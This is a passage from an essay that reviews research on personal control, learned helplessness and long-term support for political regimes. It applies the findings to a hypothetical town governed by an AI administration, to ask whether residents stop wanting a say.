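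Residents who controlled the visits did better in health, mood and activity than those who had random visits or none. Residents who could not control the visits but knew when to expect them also did better, and Schulz found no clear advantage of control over predictability. With ten people in each group, though, the experiment could reliably detect an extra benefit of control only if it was well over one standard deviation.

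If predictability is enough, an AI-run administration could provide many of the benefits of control without giving anyone a say. It could tell Nadia months in advance when it would decide on her licence and on what grounds. She would probably sleep better but have no more influence over the decision.

Predictability explains Langer and Rodin's results less convincingly. A nurse can water a plant as regularly as its owner can, and residents who are told which night to see a film know when it is on. But the second-floor residents may have been less able to predict what the staff would decide about other parts of their day.

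Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up the residents 24, 30 and 42 months after the experiment and reported in 1978 that the benefits had not lasted. The groups that had gained from the visits also showed signs of decline.

The visits had ended with the experiment, and losing control a second time may have been worse than never regaining it. But the group that had known the visiting schedule without controlling it also declined, so the loss of control can't be the whole explanation. Both groups had got used to expecting a visitor, and perhaps missed having something to look forward to. The decline may also have been partly chance, since a couple of people falling ill can change the average of a group of ten.

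This seems to conflict with Rodin and Langer's finding that the benefits lasted 18 months. Those benefits may have lasted because the residents had been given a plant and told they were responsible for themselves, and neither has a set end date. A livelier resident may also get more company, which could keep her lively. It is just as possible that one or both follow-ups mostly picked up chance differences between small groups.

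Schulz and Hanusa's result suggests that testing whether people want control by giving it to them temporarily may harm them. If the AI-run town let Joan have real influence for a year, she might come to rely on it, and losing it again could leave her worse off than if the town had never run the test.

### When staff reward dependence

Residents may also have reasons to do less than they can. To study this, the psychologist Margret Baltes and her colleagues watched what residents did and how others responded. Barton, Baltes and Orzech (1980), in *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care*, observed 36 residents and 17 staff over 23 days as residents got ready for the day. They recorded 563 actions by residents and 865 by staff.

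Residents mostly did things for themselves, but staff most often supported dependence, for example by dressing someone who could have managed alone. Even when a resident acted independently, staff were more likely to respond by supporting dependence than independence.

*On the social ecology of dependence and independence* reports a longer replication that followed 40 residents for three 14-day periods, three months apart. People around the residents consistently responded with support when residents let others care for them, but showed no particular response when residents looked after themselves.

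A resident who buttons her own cardigan may do it in silence, but if she waits, someone will come to help and perhaps chat. She may look as if she has given up, but waiting gets her company and gives her some control over whether people pay attention to her. The town's complaints file would not show this kind of control either. Someone in the town might leave a housing form blank because the administration sends a person to help anyone who doesn't finish it.

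These observations show only which behaviors tended to follow which, so they can't prove that staff caused the dependence. Staff may have stepped in because they had a dozen people to get to breakfast, or because they saw that a resident was struggling. But Barton and colleagues cite earlier findings that residents become more or less dependent when others respond to them differently, which makes it plausible that staff contribute.

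The same studies give some reason to doubt that residents had stopped wanting to do things for themselves. Residents kept doing so with little encouragement, and Barton and colleagues suggest they may have found it rewarding in itself. In the replication, residents also behaved similarly regardless of how long they had lived in the home. If people gradually lost the wish to look after themselves, long-term residents should have been more dependent.

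This evidence is indirect, though. People may brush their own hair out of habit, and someone can want to do things for themselves without wanting a say in how the home is run. The replication also compared people who had arrived at different times, so those who gave up soonest may have died or moved elsewhere before anyone observed them.

### Trials and reviews since then

Later research supports a link between autonomy and well-being more strongly than it supports the claim that restoring control causes improvement. In *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences*, Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues (2023) reviewed 30 reports and combined the results of 18 studies of autonomy and well-being. Residents who felt more autonomous tended to have higher well-being (a correlation of 0.33), while those who felt more controlled tended to have somewhat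 lower well-being (−0.16).

These figures measure whether residents act willingly, not whether they have control, and they are only correlations. Healthier residents can do more of what they like, and staff may give them more freedom, so some of the correlation probably arises because well-being increases autonomy.

Psychologists have been asking about restored control since the 1970s, but Bradshaw and colleagues found only two randomized trials. One reduced residents' anxiety, and the other increased their physical activity. The trials' methods differed too much for their results to be combined, but both results fit Langer and Rodin's general claim that residents respond when a home gives them more autonomy.

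Other researchers have run experiments closer to Langer and Rodin's. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* describes one that gave 14 residents a message about personal control and real opportunities to exercise it. Another 14 heard about the home's commitment to caring for them. The experiment tested whether the residents with choices would feel more competent and think better of themselves. With just 28 residents, it could answer this only roughly.

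Andresen and Puggaard (2008), in *Autonomy among physically frail older people in nursing home settings*, planned a study of 55 residents in nine Danish homes. Each resident would name the daily activities that mattered most to them and get a programme built around those activities. The researchers would measure perceived autonomy at the start and after 12 and 24 weeks. This design avoids a weakness of the plant experiment, which gave residents control over things some may not have cared about.

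Some homes have instead changed how they operate. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* describes an American facility that let residents decide when to get up and have breakfast. It also cites research in which adverse health events fell after the layout and routine became more homelike. Changes like these affect a resident's day much more than a film night does. But they usually come with new buildings, different staffing or an enthusiastic manager, so it is hard to tell how much of any benefit comes from choice.

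### What residents say they want

Nearly all this research measured how active, happy or healthy residents were, or whether they survived. Some studies also measured how much autonomy residents felt they had. Hardly any measured how much control residents wanted, although Reid, Haas and Hawkings' questionnaire on desired control had been available since 1977.

A good response to restored control doesn't show that residents had wanted it. A resident might never have missed choosing her film night and still enjoy it once she could, as self-determination theory predicts. Someone who badly wanted to run her own life might also get nothing from being given a plant to look after, and she would be counted as unresponsive in the experiment.

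The closest evidence on whether residents still want control comes from studies that asked them what they wanted. *Wishes and Needs of Nursing Home Residents*, a 2022 review of 41 studies, found that in more than half of the studies, residents considered it essential to do things for themselves, have a say in decisions and keep as much autonomy as possible. They wanted to decide when to go to bed, what to wear, what to eat and who shared their room. One resident, who was waiting for a nurse to test her swallowing so that she could eat bread again, described herself as determined to be as independent as she could.

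This is decent evidence that many people still want everyday control after moving into a home. It doesn't show how many have stopped wanting control, because a review of residents' wishes mostly covers the wishes they still have. Researchers also can't interview residents who are too unwell or unwilling to talk, and the most resigned may be the least likely to volunteer.

A study of whether the desire for control fades would have to start before people moved into a nursing home. It would also need to follow similar people who stayed in their own homes, since illness and age may change what anyone wants. Nursing homes that gave residents different amounts of choice would make the best comparison. If the desire fell faster where residents had less choice, that would suggest losing control was the cause.

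We would learn little about the town's 28-year-old even from such a study. Most nursing-home residents chose their own bedtimes and breakfasts for decades before they moved in, so they know what they have lost.

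## What learned helplessness does to trying and to wanting

Victor stopped applying for his workshop after four rejections. Learned helplessness is the best-known psychological account of why someone in his position gives up. The term refers to the passivity and fear that follow uncontrollable harm but don't follow equal harm that can be controlled. The research began with dogs, which can't report what they want, so researchers have mostly measured whether they try.

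### Three groups of dogs

In the mid-1960s, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania noticed that dogs they had given unavoidable electric shocks later failed to escape shocks in a different place, although they only had to jump over a barrier. Two graduate students, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, wanted to know whether the shocks caused this or the lack of control over them. Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, describe the experiment they ran in 1967 with three groups of eight dogs:

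- Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel with their noses.
- Each dog in the second group was "yoked" to one in the first. Its shocks started and stopped at the same moments as its partner's, but pressing the panel did nothing.
- Dogs in the third group got no shocks.

A day later, the researchers put every dog in a box where it could end a shock by jumping over a barrier. The first and third groups did this readily, but six of the eight yoked dogs never escaped. The first two groups had received identical shocks, so the shocks alone could not explain the difference.

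Of about 150 dogs that received inescapable shocks between 1965 and 1969, roughly two thirds later failed to escape shocks when they could. The rest escaped normally, and none fell between the two groups. About 5% of dogs with no earlier shocks also failed to escape. Maier and Seligman suspected that the dogs' lives before the laboratory explained the difference. In another experiment, they let dogs learn to end shocks before giving them shocks they couldn't end. These dogs did not become helpless, an effect Maier and Seligman called immunization.

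A helpless dog would run about for half a minute, then lie down and whine until the shock ended. But if the researchers opened a door on the far side of the box at the end of a session, the same dog would often leap across the barrier to get out. It had stopped trying to escape the shock, but evidently it could still jump and still wanted to leave.

### What counts as control

Maier and Seligman defined control by comparing two probabilities. An outcome is controllable if there is some act for which

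P(outcome | act) ≠ P(outcome | no act)

An outcome is uncontrollable if nothing an animal can do changes its probability. Suppose 30% of residents who appeal a rejected housing claim get the money, and so do 30% of those who don't appeal. Appealing then achieves nothing. To find this out, a resident would have to know what happens to people who don't appeal.

The definition of control doesn't require good options. If complaining would lower Nadia's chance of renewing her licence from 95% to 80%, she has control over the renewal because she can keep the better odds by staying quiet, even though most people wouldn't call that having a say.

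According to the original theory, the yoked dogs learned that nothing they did affected when the shocks ended, and they expected the same in the next place. This expectation gave them less reason to try. It also made it harder to notice when something did work, so a dog that escaped once might not learn from it.

### The theory turned around

Two early findings were hard to explain with this theory. The dogs' helplessness lasted only two or three days, which is odd if they had learned it. Uncontrollable shocks also disturbed animals' sleep, appetite and social behaviour, but the theory explained only why they failed to escape.

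Maier and Seligman (2016), in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, concluded that they had got it backwards. They now think passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged harm, and that animals learn control, which prevents the passivity. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, describe the brain circuit behind this claim. Most of the evidence comes from male rats that received shocks to the tail. One group could stop the shocks by turning a wheel, while their yoked partners could not. The circuit works roughly as follows:

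1. Shocks excite the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem. Its cells release serotonin in regions that govern fear and escape, which makes the rat more fearful and less likely to flee. The signals that excite these cells are equally strong whether or not the rat has control.
2. If turning the wheel ends the shock, a circuit that includes the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, detects the connection.
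3. The prefrontal cortex then activates cells that inhibit the serotonin cells.
4. Without control, this inhibition is missing. The serotonin cells stay oversensitive for a few days, which would explain why helplessness is so brief.

Researchers switched off the prefrontal cortex in rats that could stop shocks by turning a wheel. The rats learned to turn the wheel as fast as usual, but later behaved as if they had never had control. Activating the same region in rats without control protected them from helplessness. So a rat can have control and use it without being protected, and protection seems to depend on whether this region is active during the shocks.

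Immunization depends on the same pathway. In one experiment, adolescent rats that had control over shocks were still protected 56 days later, as adults. Rats that had learned to stop shocks also coped better with defeat by another rat a week later. Activating the prefrontal cortex without any shocks did not immunize rats, but activating it during shocks they couldn't control did. So immunization seems to depend on this region being active during harm, whether or not the rat has control.

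The revised theory explains the dogs' brief passivity better than the original did, but it makes Victor's behavior harder to explain. If the effect of uncontrollable harm on the brain fades within days, it can't by itself explain why someone goes decades without applying. Either the harm has to continue, or something else, such as his beliefs, has to keep him from trying.

Control also doesn't protect female rats. They learn to turn the wheel as well as males do, but afterwards they are as fearful and passive as females that had no control. They seem to learn the response through a habit circuit, whereas males learn it through a circuit that tracks whether their actions work. When researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the females' prefrontal cortex, the females used the same circuit as males, and control protected them. Baratta and colleagues say that nobody knows whether anything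 similar happens in humans.

*Is Learned Helplessness Learned* (2021) objects that the evidence is not enough to show that helplessness is never learned. Laboratory rats have probably never learned to expect control, so a yoked rat has no such expectation to lose. In this respect, the rat is more like the town's 28-year-old than like Victor. The paper proposes letting animals control a stressor for a long time and then taking that control away.

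In the immunization experiments, animals that had control before losing it were less helpless than animals that never had it. But both the control and the loss were brief, so the experiments don't show what happens when someone who has run their own affairs for forty years loses control for the next thirty.

*Learned helplessness and learned controllability* (2025), a review published two years after the account by Baratta and colleagues, offers the hypothesis that therapists could make people more resilient by teaching them to see the connection between what they do and what follows. If this is right, the town's residents would need practice at influencing decisions as well as permission to do so.

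### Losing interest in sugar

Shocks can also reduce an animal's interest in rewards. Rats normally prefer sugar water to plain water, and researchers often treat a weaker preference as a sign that an animal enjoys or wants things less. According to Baratta and colleagues, escapable and inescapable shocks weaken this preference equally, and they also reduce daily wheel running by the same amount.

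Harm made the rats less interested in rewards whether or not they could control it, while only uncontrollable harm made them passive. This is good evidence that wanting can decrease without trying decreasing too, at least in male rats over a few days. But it is only indirect evidence about a desire for control, because a rat that still likes sugar may not care how it gets the sugar.

### Loud noises and sliders

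The best-known early experiment with people used noise instead of shocks. Hiroto (1974), in *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, told two groups of students that they could do something to stop a loud tone, but this was true for only one group, who could stop it by pressing a button. A third group skipped this stage. All 96 students then tried to stop the tone by sliding a knob to the correct side of a box. Students who had faced the inescapable tone failed on more than half of the 18 trials, compared with 13% for those who had been able to stop it and 11% for those who had skipped the first stage.

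Beliefs had a similar effect. Students who generally attributed outcomes to outside forces prevented the tone on an average of 3.1 trials, compared with 6.2 for those who attributed outcomes to their own actions. Students who were told that the second task was a guessing game averaged 3.2, compared with 6.1 for those who were told that it depended on skill.

But Hiroto's students who couldn't stop the tone heard it for five seconds each time, while those who could stop it heard it for an average of 1.4 seconds. He argued that this didn't matter because both groups rated the tone as about equally unpleasant. The difference looks more serious now than in 1974, since Maier and Seligman have come to think that prolonged harm produces passivity by itself.

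Uncontrollable outcomes don't always make people passive. Roth and Bootzin (1974) gave some of their 28 students random feedback on a series of puzzles, and these students then made more attempts to control something unpleasant. The result fits Wortman and Brehm's idea that people try harder before they give up.

Psychologists also had to explain why some people give up on one task and others on nearly everything. In 1978, Lyn Abramson and her colleagues revised the theory to include how people explain their failures. As *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* summarizes it, people can blame themselves or their circumstances, see the cause as lasting or temporary, and think it affects everything or just one area. Victor might still appeal a benefits decision if he thinks the system always rejects workshops, but he probably won't if he thinks he is hopeless with officials.

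*Causal inference and learned helplessness* (Hew and Bramley, 2026) reports an experiment that separated control from reward. The 93 participants moved sliders on a screen to keep another slider inside a target zone. They lost 1 point for each move and earned 5 for each moment the slider was in the zone. During training, half the participants had much less control, because their moves had erratic effects and the slider they were trying to keep in the zone drifted more at random. In the test that followed, everyone had the same high level of control.

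Participants who had trained with little control made about 4.6 fewer moves in the test (p = .01), even though control had returned. Enlarging the target zone made points easier to earn but had no detectable effect on how often people acted. Nothing suggests that the less active participants cared less about points, but the experiment didn't measure this.

By contrast, Teodorescu and Erev (2014) found in *Learned Helplessness and Learned Prevalence* that how often exploring brought a reward was a better predictor of whether people kept exploring than how much control they felt they had. Their task differs a lot from Hew and Bramley's, in which each person's target zone stayed the same size throughout, so no one went from a larger zone to a smaller one. If Teodorescu and Erev's finding holds for the town, an appeals process in which one appeal in fifty succeeds would not keep many people appealing,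 even if it kept them wanting to win.

All of these experiments used noise, puzzles or points in a short session. They show that a lack of effort can carry over from one task to the next, but not that it lasts for years or spreads from planning applications to the rest of people's lives.

### How Victor stops applying

A simple calculation shows how someone can stop trying without wanting anything less. Suppose Victor applies only if

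believed chance of success × benefit > cost

The workshop is worth 100 to him and an application costs him 18 in fees and effort. At first he has no idea how the system decides, so he puts his chances at 50%. He then updates his estimate with a standard rule for learning from experience:

believed chance = (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

| Rejections so far | Believed chance | Chance × benefit | Applies? |
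|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 | Yes |
| 1 | 33% | 33 | Yes |
| 2 | 25% | 25 | Yes |
| 3 | 20% | 20 | Yes |
| 4 | 17% | 17 | No |

Suppose the administration changes its rules a year later and begins approving half of all workshop applications. The workshop is still worth 100 to Victor, so applying would now be worth 50 − 18 = 32 to him on average. But he doesn't apply, so he gets no new evidence and still puts his chances at 17%.

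Joan is inactive for a different reason. If a workshop is worth only 10 to her, she won't pay 18 to apply even if approval is certain. Victor would apply again if the town credibly promised approval, but Joan wouldn't, so the promise would let the town tell them apart, which it can't do from its records.

The same arithmetic roughly illustrates immunization. If Victor had won five applications under the old council and thought the system still worked the same way, he would start with a believed chance of 6/7 and give up only after his 27th rejection. If the 28-year-old had heard from neighbours that applying is pointless and put her chances at 10%, she would never apply, even though she has never had an application rejected.

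Some people may start out more pessimistic than others, whatever the situation. *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* measured people's belief that a costly action would prevent something bad. The belief was fairly stable across two tasks and two occasions, and people who held it more strongly tended to report more positive feelings.

The calculation leaves out one reason to keep trying. Victor considers only the next application, but a success could also teach him that later ones are worth making. Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan (2008), in *Psychiatry*, include the value of this information. Their paper is a companion to the Bayesian model of control that Huys and Dayan published in 2009. It treats control as how reliably an action brings the same result. Imagine a slot machine that a person has played N times, and that has paid a particular amount on n of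 them. The chance that it will pay that amount next time is

(α × b + n) / (α + N)

Here b is the probability the person assigned to that payout before playing, and α is how random they expect machines to be. Say there are five possible payouts, so b is 20%, and one of them has come up in three of five plays. With α at 0, the person expects it 60% of the time. With α at 5, they expect it 40% of the time, and with a very large α their estimate stays close to 20%.

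Someone with a large α learns little from success. They have little reason to try a new machine, because even if it paid well, they wouldn't count on it paying well again. Someone who believes in control has more reason to explore, because they expect a good machine to stay good. So if Victor thinks the system is arbitrary, one surprising approval might not restore his confidence.

Huys and colleagues tested the model on 17 healthy people and 15 with major depression, who chose between slot machines in an imaginary casino. They used each person's choices to estimate how much control the person assumed and how much the payouts mattered to them. People who reported more hopelessness acted as if they had less control. This link was much stronger in the second half of the experiment, after everyone had played unreliable machines in the first half. People who reported enjoying things less were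 less responsive to payouts.

So low belief in control and low interest in the reward are separate reasons for doing nothing, and people's choices can be used to tell them apart. But the experiment was small, and the depressed participants played without pay for ethical reasons, which gave them less reason to care about payouts. It also measured interest in winning points, not in having control. Someone could care a lot about payouts and still be happy to let another person choose the machines.

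### Comfort without control

Joan's benefits arrive on time whatever she does, so by Maier and Seligman's definition they are as uncontrollable as the yoked dogs' shocks. Their original theory led them to predict that an animal given food regardless of its behaviour would later be slow to learn how to get food for itself. The revised theory attributes passivity to prolonged harm, so it gives no such reason to expect passivity from free food.

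Experiments with people don't settle the question. People have an automatic tendency to act when a reward is on offer, even when holding back would bring more reward. *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* (Dorfman and Gershman, 2019) found that this tendency was stronger when people had less control over the reward. In *Transcranial direct-current stimulation enhances Pavlovian tendencies during intermittent loss of control* (2023), less control did not reliably strengthen it. Neither result suggests that uncontrollable rewards make people passive the way uncontrollable shocks do, but both concern quick choices in a laboratory.

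Animals of many species will work for some of their food even when the same food is free, a behaviour known as contrafreeloading. They may like making things happen, or they may be keeping track of a food source they could need later. Either way, they can still have a reason to act when they have enough. But animals usually contrafreeload when the work is easy, and pressing a lever is very different from wanting a say in planning. Joan might satisfy the same motive by growing vegetables.

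Comfort can still stop people from trying without making them helpless. In Victor's calculation, the benefit of trying is how much better things would be if he succeeded. If Joan's life is already going well, she has little to gain from an appeal, so she doesn't make one and never learns whether it would work.

This may do her no harm for years. *Internality and the internalisation of failure* notes that uncontrollable environments can be benign for a time, but that people need control to respond successfully to new threats and opportunities. If the system cut Joan's payments, she would have a lot to gain from an appeal but, like the 28-year-old, no experience of winning one to make her think it worth the trouble.

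Baratta and colleagues also suggest that people who experience only good things may not become immunized, because activating the prefrontal cortex immunized rats only when done during shocks. The 28-year-old has probably had some practice dealing with bad things outside the administration, such as a difficult boss or a failed exam. In male rats, control over one kind of harm protected against another, so that practice might keep her from despair. But she wouldn't learn from it which form to fill in, or whether anyone would act on the form.

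## Whether time under a regime makes people support it

Laboratory experiments last minutes or days, but people live under governments for decades. Surveys can show whether living under a political system for a long time makes people support it. If it does, residents of the AI-run town might grow fonder of the administration every year, even if it never improved.

### Eight and a half years

In a 2015 study in *Science*, the economists Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln and Matthias Schündeln found that people who had spent longer under democracy supported it more than others surveyed in the same country and year. The study used 380,000 survey responses from 104 countries between 1994 and 2013, according to Goethe University Frankfurt's *Love for democracy takes time*. About 8.5 extra years of democracy made as much difference to support as having a secondary education instead of a primary one.

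Fuchs-Schündeln thinks people grow more supportive of any political system as they live under it, including autocracy. She adds that economic hardship or repression can outweigh habit, which would explain why people sometimes overthrow regimes they have lived under for decades.

Her claim about autocracies matters most for the town, but comparisons like these can't test it separately. Among people of the same age, each extra year lived under democracy is one less year lived under autocracy. The same data could mean that living under democracy makes people support democracy, that living under autocracy makes them support autocracy, or both.

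### An Argentine and a Chilean

*(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support* (Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a democracy's performance also matters. It uses surveys from 110 countries and counts the years each person had lived under democracy since age six.

Argentina became a democracy in 1983 and Chile in 1990. By 2018, a 40-year-old Argentine had lived through 35 years of democracy since turning six, and a 40-year-old Chilean through 29. Twenty-year-olds in both countries had lived through 15. If Argentines supported democracy more than Chileans did among the 20-year-olds, the gap couldn't come from their years of democracy, so it would reflect other differences between the countries. If the gap was wider among the 40-year-olds, the extra amount would be an estimate of how much six more years of democracy raise support for it.

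The study made many such comparisons at once and tracked how each age group's views changed from one survey to the next. Its main measure of support combined people's ratings of a democratic system, army rule, rule by experts, and a strong leader who doesn't have to bother with parliament and elections.

Ten more years of democracy raised support by only about 4% of a standard deviation. People who had finished high school scored about 20% of a standard deviation higher than people who hadn't, so it would take nearly 50 years of democracy to make the same difference. Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln put the equivalent at 8.5 years, which suggests a much larger effect, but they compared other levels of education and used a different statistical model.

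Ten years of democracy also amounts to nearly a third of the gap in support between Hong Kong and mainland China, if that gap is about an eighth of a standard deviation. (The published paper gives this figure in one place and 6.5% in another. The eighth is close to the 13% in a 2023 draft by Acemoglu and colleagues.)

Results from other surveys in Asia and Latin America vary a lot, though Acemoglu and colleagues describe them as very similar. The effects in 14 Asian countries were considerably larger than in the main sample. In Latin America, five of the eight estimates could not be distinguished from zero, and two of those five were slightly negative.

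### Could something else explain it?

Countries often become democratic while they are changing in other ways. If young people in those countries were already becoming more liberal, for example, they might support democracy more, however long they had lived under it. Acemoglu and colleagues checked for this in several ways.

They first tested whether democracy in the ten years before a person's birth predicted their support for it. It didn't, which suggests that long-term trends in a country's attitudes don't explain the result. It also suggests that parents don't pass on much of their support, since they had lived through those years. The town's 28-year-old might therefore inherit little of her mother's attachment to the old council.

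They then tested 24 attitudes that democracy shouldn't affect much, such as whether people minded having heavy drinkers as neighbours. Only one was even marginally linked to years of democracy. When they repeated both checks with years of good and bad performance counted separately, 49 of 432 estimates were statistically significant, although chance alone would produce about 22. They attribute these results to the number of tests, and none of the estimates remained significant after they corrected for it. Many of the tests also overlap, so false positives could plausibly occur together.

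Another check used waves of democratization. When countries in a region become democratic, neighbours with a similar political history often follow. The researchers predicted each person's years under democracy from changes in those neighbouring countries, then used the predictions in place of the actual years. This instrumental-variables method gave similar results. It is valid only if the neighbours' changes affect people's views solely through their own country's government. That is a strong assumption, since people can watch a revolution next door on television and change their minds before anything happens at home.

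They also studied immigrants who had moved to one of 17 European democracies at the age of 12 or older. Those who had lived under democracy longer before moving tended to support it more, though the estimates were less precise. People who leave a dictatorship may like it less than those who stay, so immigrants are not an ideal group for measuring how much people get used to living under one.

None of these checks is conclusive, but something else is unlikely to have produced the same pattern in all of them. Years under democracy probably increase people's support for it slightly.

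### Democracies that work

Acemoglu and colleagues next divided each person's years under democracy into successful and unsuccessful ones, using four measures of performance. The second column below gives the effect of ten more years of successful democracy, as a percentage of a standard deviation. The next two columns give standardized coefficients, and the last gives the p-value for the difference between them.

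| A year counts as successful if | Ten successful years | Successful democracy | Unsuccessful democracy | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth is no more than one standard deviation below average | 4% | 0.069 | −0.031 | .002 |
| Corruption is below the median | 4.5% | 0.096 | −0.021 | .002 |
| There is no armed conflict within the country | 5% | 0.086 | 0.033 | .087 |
| Public spending is no more than one standard deviation below average | 8% | 0.136 | 0.019 | <.001 |

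Almost all of the effect of time under democracy on support for it comes from successful years. In a 2022 draft, Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that these years accounted for 98% of the effect when they measured success by economic growth. The evidence is weakest when success is measured by peace, because the difference between the effects of successful and unsuccessful years could be due to chance.

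About three quarters of all years count as "successful" for growth, so the result mostly reflects the difference between slumps and ordinary years. Democracies apparently win support as long as they avoid performing badly.

The same study found no sign that people who had lived through good years under an autocracy were more or less supportive of democracy than people who had lived through bad ones. The 2022 draft notes that this contradicts the common belief that people in China don't demand democracy because the economy has grown so fast.

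Acemoglu and colleagues offer three possible reasons. People may have settled views about what autocracies can deliver, they may expect less from autocracies, or autocracies may hide their failures. Any of these could also be true in the town. If so, the administration's punctual payments may not be why Joan comes to accept it.

### Experts instead of government

One survey question comes close to describing the town. It asked people to rate a system in which experts, rather than the government, make decisions according to what they think is best for the country. Acemoglu and colleagues counted a low rating as support for democracy. They included the question partly because dictatorships, such as Augusto Pinochet's in Chile, have used rule by experts to justify themselves.

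Of the four questions in the index, the one about rule by experts had the strongest link to years of democracy. Its coefficient was 0.080, compared with 0.048 for the question about rating a democratic system and less for the other two. Ten more years of democracy reduced support for rule by experts by nearly 5% of a standard deviation (calculated from the published coefficients). In the Asian surveys, the coefficient was more than twice as large.

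This suggests that people who have lived under an elected government for longer are less willing to hand its decisions to specialists. Conversely, the town's residents may become more willing to leave planning to the system the longer they go without a council.

But the question is vague. It contrasts experts with "government" without mentioning elections, so someone might prefer experts only because they dislike the party in power. Respondents also rate how good an arrangement is, not whether they want a say in it. They were probably imagining human experts, whom a future government could dismiss.

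### Growing up under a dictatorship

Other researchers have studied people who grew up under dictatorships and later lived in democracies. In *Dictators and Their Subjects*, Neundorf and Pop-Eleches (2020) write that people may respond to a regime's attempts to shape their views by accepting its ideas, losing interest in politics, or turning against what it stands for.

Some evidence suggests that people come to accept a regime they live under. The political scientists Grigore Pop-Eleches and Joshua Tucker found that people who had lived under communism for longer were more likely to combine left-wing and authoritarian views. They also linked life under communism to lower support for democracy, and their results suggest that communism influenced adults at least as much as children. It had less effect on women, possibly because they went to church more often and heard different ideas there.

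But people also turn against regimes. Elias Dinas and Ksenia Northmore-Ball found that people in countries that had recently been right-wing dictatorships leaned further left, and that more repressive regimes provoked a stronger reaction against their ideology.

A gentler autocracy may therefore have a stronger lasting effect on people's views. *How Do Inclusionary and Exclusionary Autocracies Affect Ordinary People?* (Neundorf, Gerschewski and Olar, 2020) compared autocracies that shared benefits widely with those that reserved them for a few, using surveys of 1.3 million people in 71 countries. People who had grown up under the more generous regimes were less satisfied with democracy later, and so were people from groups their regime had favoured. Someone who gained from the old regime may be disappointed with a particular democracy without wanting to abolish it, so lower satisfaction doesn't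 necessarily mean less support for democracy. But the town's administration pays everyone's benefits on time and represses nobody openly, so this result suggests it has a better chance of winning residents over than most dictatorships have.

Prosperity may matter too, at least early in adulthood. *Early adulthood economic experiences and the formation of democratic support* (2022) looked at the economy people had lived through between the ages of 18 and 28. Those who had seen it do well under a democracy supported democracy more for most of their lives, while those who had seen it do well under an autocracy supported democracy less.

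This conflicts with the finding that an autocracy's performance makes no difference. Acemoglu and colleagues counted years throughout life, which could hide an effect that was strong for only a decade. But when they looked at different ages separately, successful democracy had a similar effect at each. If experience in early adulthood matters most, the town's 28-year-old has just spent those years under an administration that works.

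These effects can also fade once the regime has gone. In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) found that East Germans wanted a larger role for the state than West Germans, especially if they were older and had lived under communism for longer. After reunification in 1990, their views moved towards those of West Germans at a rate that would close the gap in one or two generations. The study was about the role of the state, not democracy, but it shows that people can lose preferences they acquired over decades under a regime. East Germans also joined a large and much richer democracy, which was a far bigger change than a town would see if it restored its council.

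Latin America seems to be a counterexample. The regional survey Latinobarómetro has found that older people there, many of whom remember a dictatorship, support democracy more than young people do. They may value democracy because they know what the alternative was like, but they have also lived under democracy for longer. In 2023, a 65-year-old Argentine had lived through about 40 years of it, while a 20-year-old had lived through about 15 since starting school. Older people's support may also come from that longer experience, or from age itself, if people grow more attached to the system they have as they get older.

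### News that students didn't want

People who seem to have no interest in something may just never have tried it. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), an 18-month study of university students in Beijing. They gave some students free software to get around China's internet censorship.

Nearly half of these students never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news sites. So censorship alone couldn't explain why they read so little uncensored news.

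The researchers also encouraged some of the students to visit foreign news sites, partly through quizzes that rewarded them for finding the answers there. These students kept reading the sites after the encouragement ended and were willing to pay more for access. What they read also changed their views. For example, they trusted the Chinese government less and became more pessimistic about the country's economy.

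Most of the students turned down something free, so their demand for the news was low at first, but a few months of trying it was enough to change that. They seem to have underestimated what the news was worth to them. If the town offered its 28-year-old a seat on a planning committee, she might refuse for the same reason. Her refusal would be weak evidence of what she would want after a few months of seeing what a committee does.

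But the experiment was about news, and wanting to know what a government does is different from wanting control over it. The students had also grown up with censorship, so the results can't show whether people who once had something and lost it would regain their interest as easily. The interest didn't spread far, and students passed only a little of what they learned to their roommates. If the same were true in the town, a few residents who discovered that they enjoyed running things might not persuade many others.

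### Familiarity, performance or indoctrination

Familiarity alone can't explain the results. If people simply come to like what they are used to, they should grow fonder of a democracy even when it performs badly, and Acemoglu and colleagues found no clear sign of this. Familiarity could still play a part, since people in badly performing democracies may have got used to democracy and been disappointed by it in the same years, and the two effects could cancel out.

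Performance explains the results for democracies better, but it doesn't explain all the results for autocracies. If people supported whichever regime performed well, those who had lived under prosperous autocracies should have been less keen on democracy than those who had lived under failing ones. The study of early adulthood found this pattern, but Acemoglu and colleagues didn't.

Indoctrination might explain why. Many autocracies control schools and the media, so they can claim credit for good years and hide bad ones. If people can't tell how well a regime is doing, its performance can't affect their support much. Neundorf and Pop-Eleches expect indoctrination to work less well when a church, union or family offers a competing account, as the Catholic Church did in communist Poland.

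People seem to judge a system mostly by what they think it has done for them, which depends on what they can find out. The town's administration could benefit from this without propaganda, because it holds the records on housing, planning and licences, and after thirty years residents have no recent council to compare it with. They could see that their own payments arrived on time, but not whether a council would have approved more workshops.

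This conclusion is most secure for democracies, less so for autocracies, and least so for the town. None of the surveys covered a place where a competent, unelected administration had governed for decades without censoring anyone.

### What an average can't show

Twenty more years of democracy raise support by about 8% of a standard deviation on average, but the surveys interview different people each time, so they can't show how much each person changed. Everyone might have become slightly more supportive, or one person in twelve might have become more supportive by a whole standard deviation while the rest didn't change. An age group's average can even shift without anyone changing their mind, for example if the regime's opponents emigrate.

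The effect is also too small to turn a town of people like Victor into a town of people like Joan. If the estimate applied there, thirty years without democracy would leave residents about 12% of a standard deviation less supportive of it than similar people who had kept it. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had kept democracy would be more supportive about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect (assuming that scores follow a bell curve). So time under a regime would explain very little about why a particular resident had stopped wanting a say.

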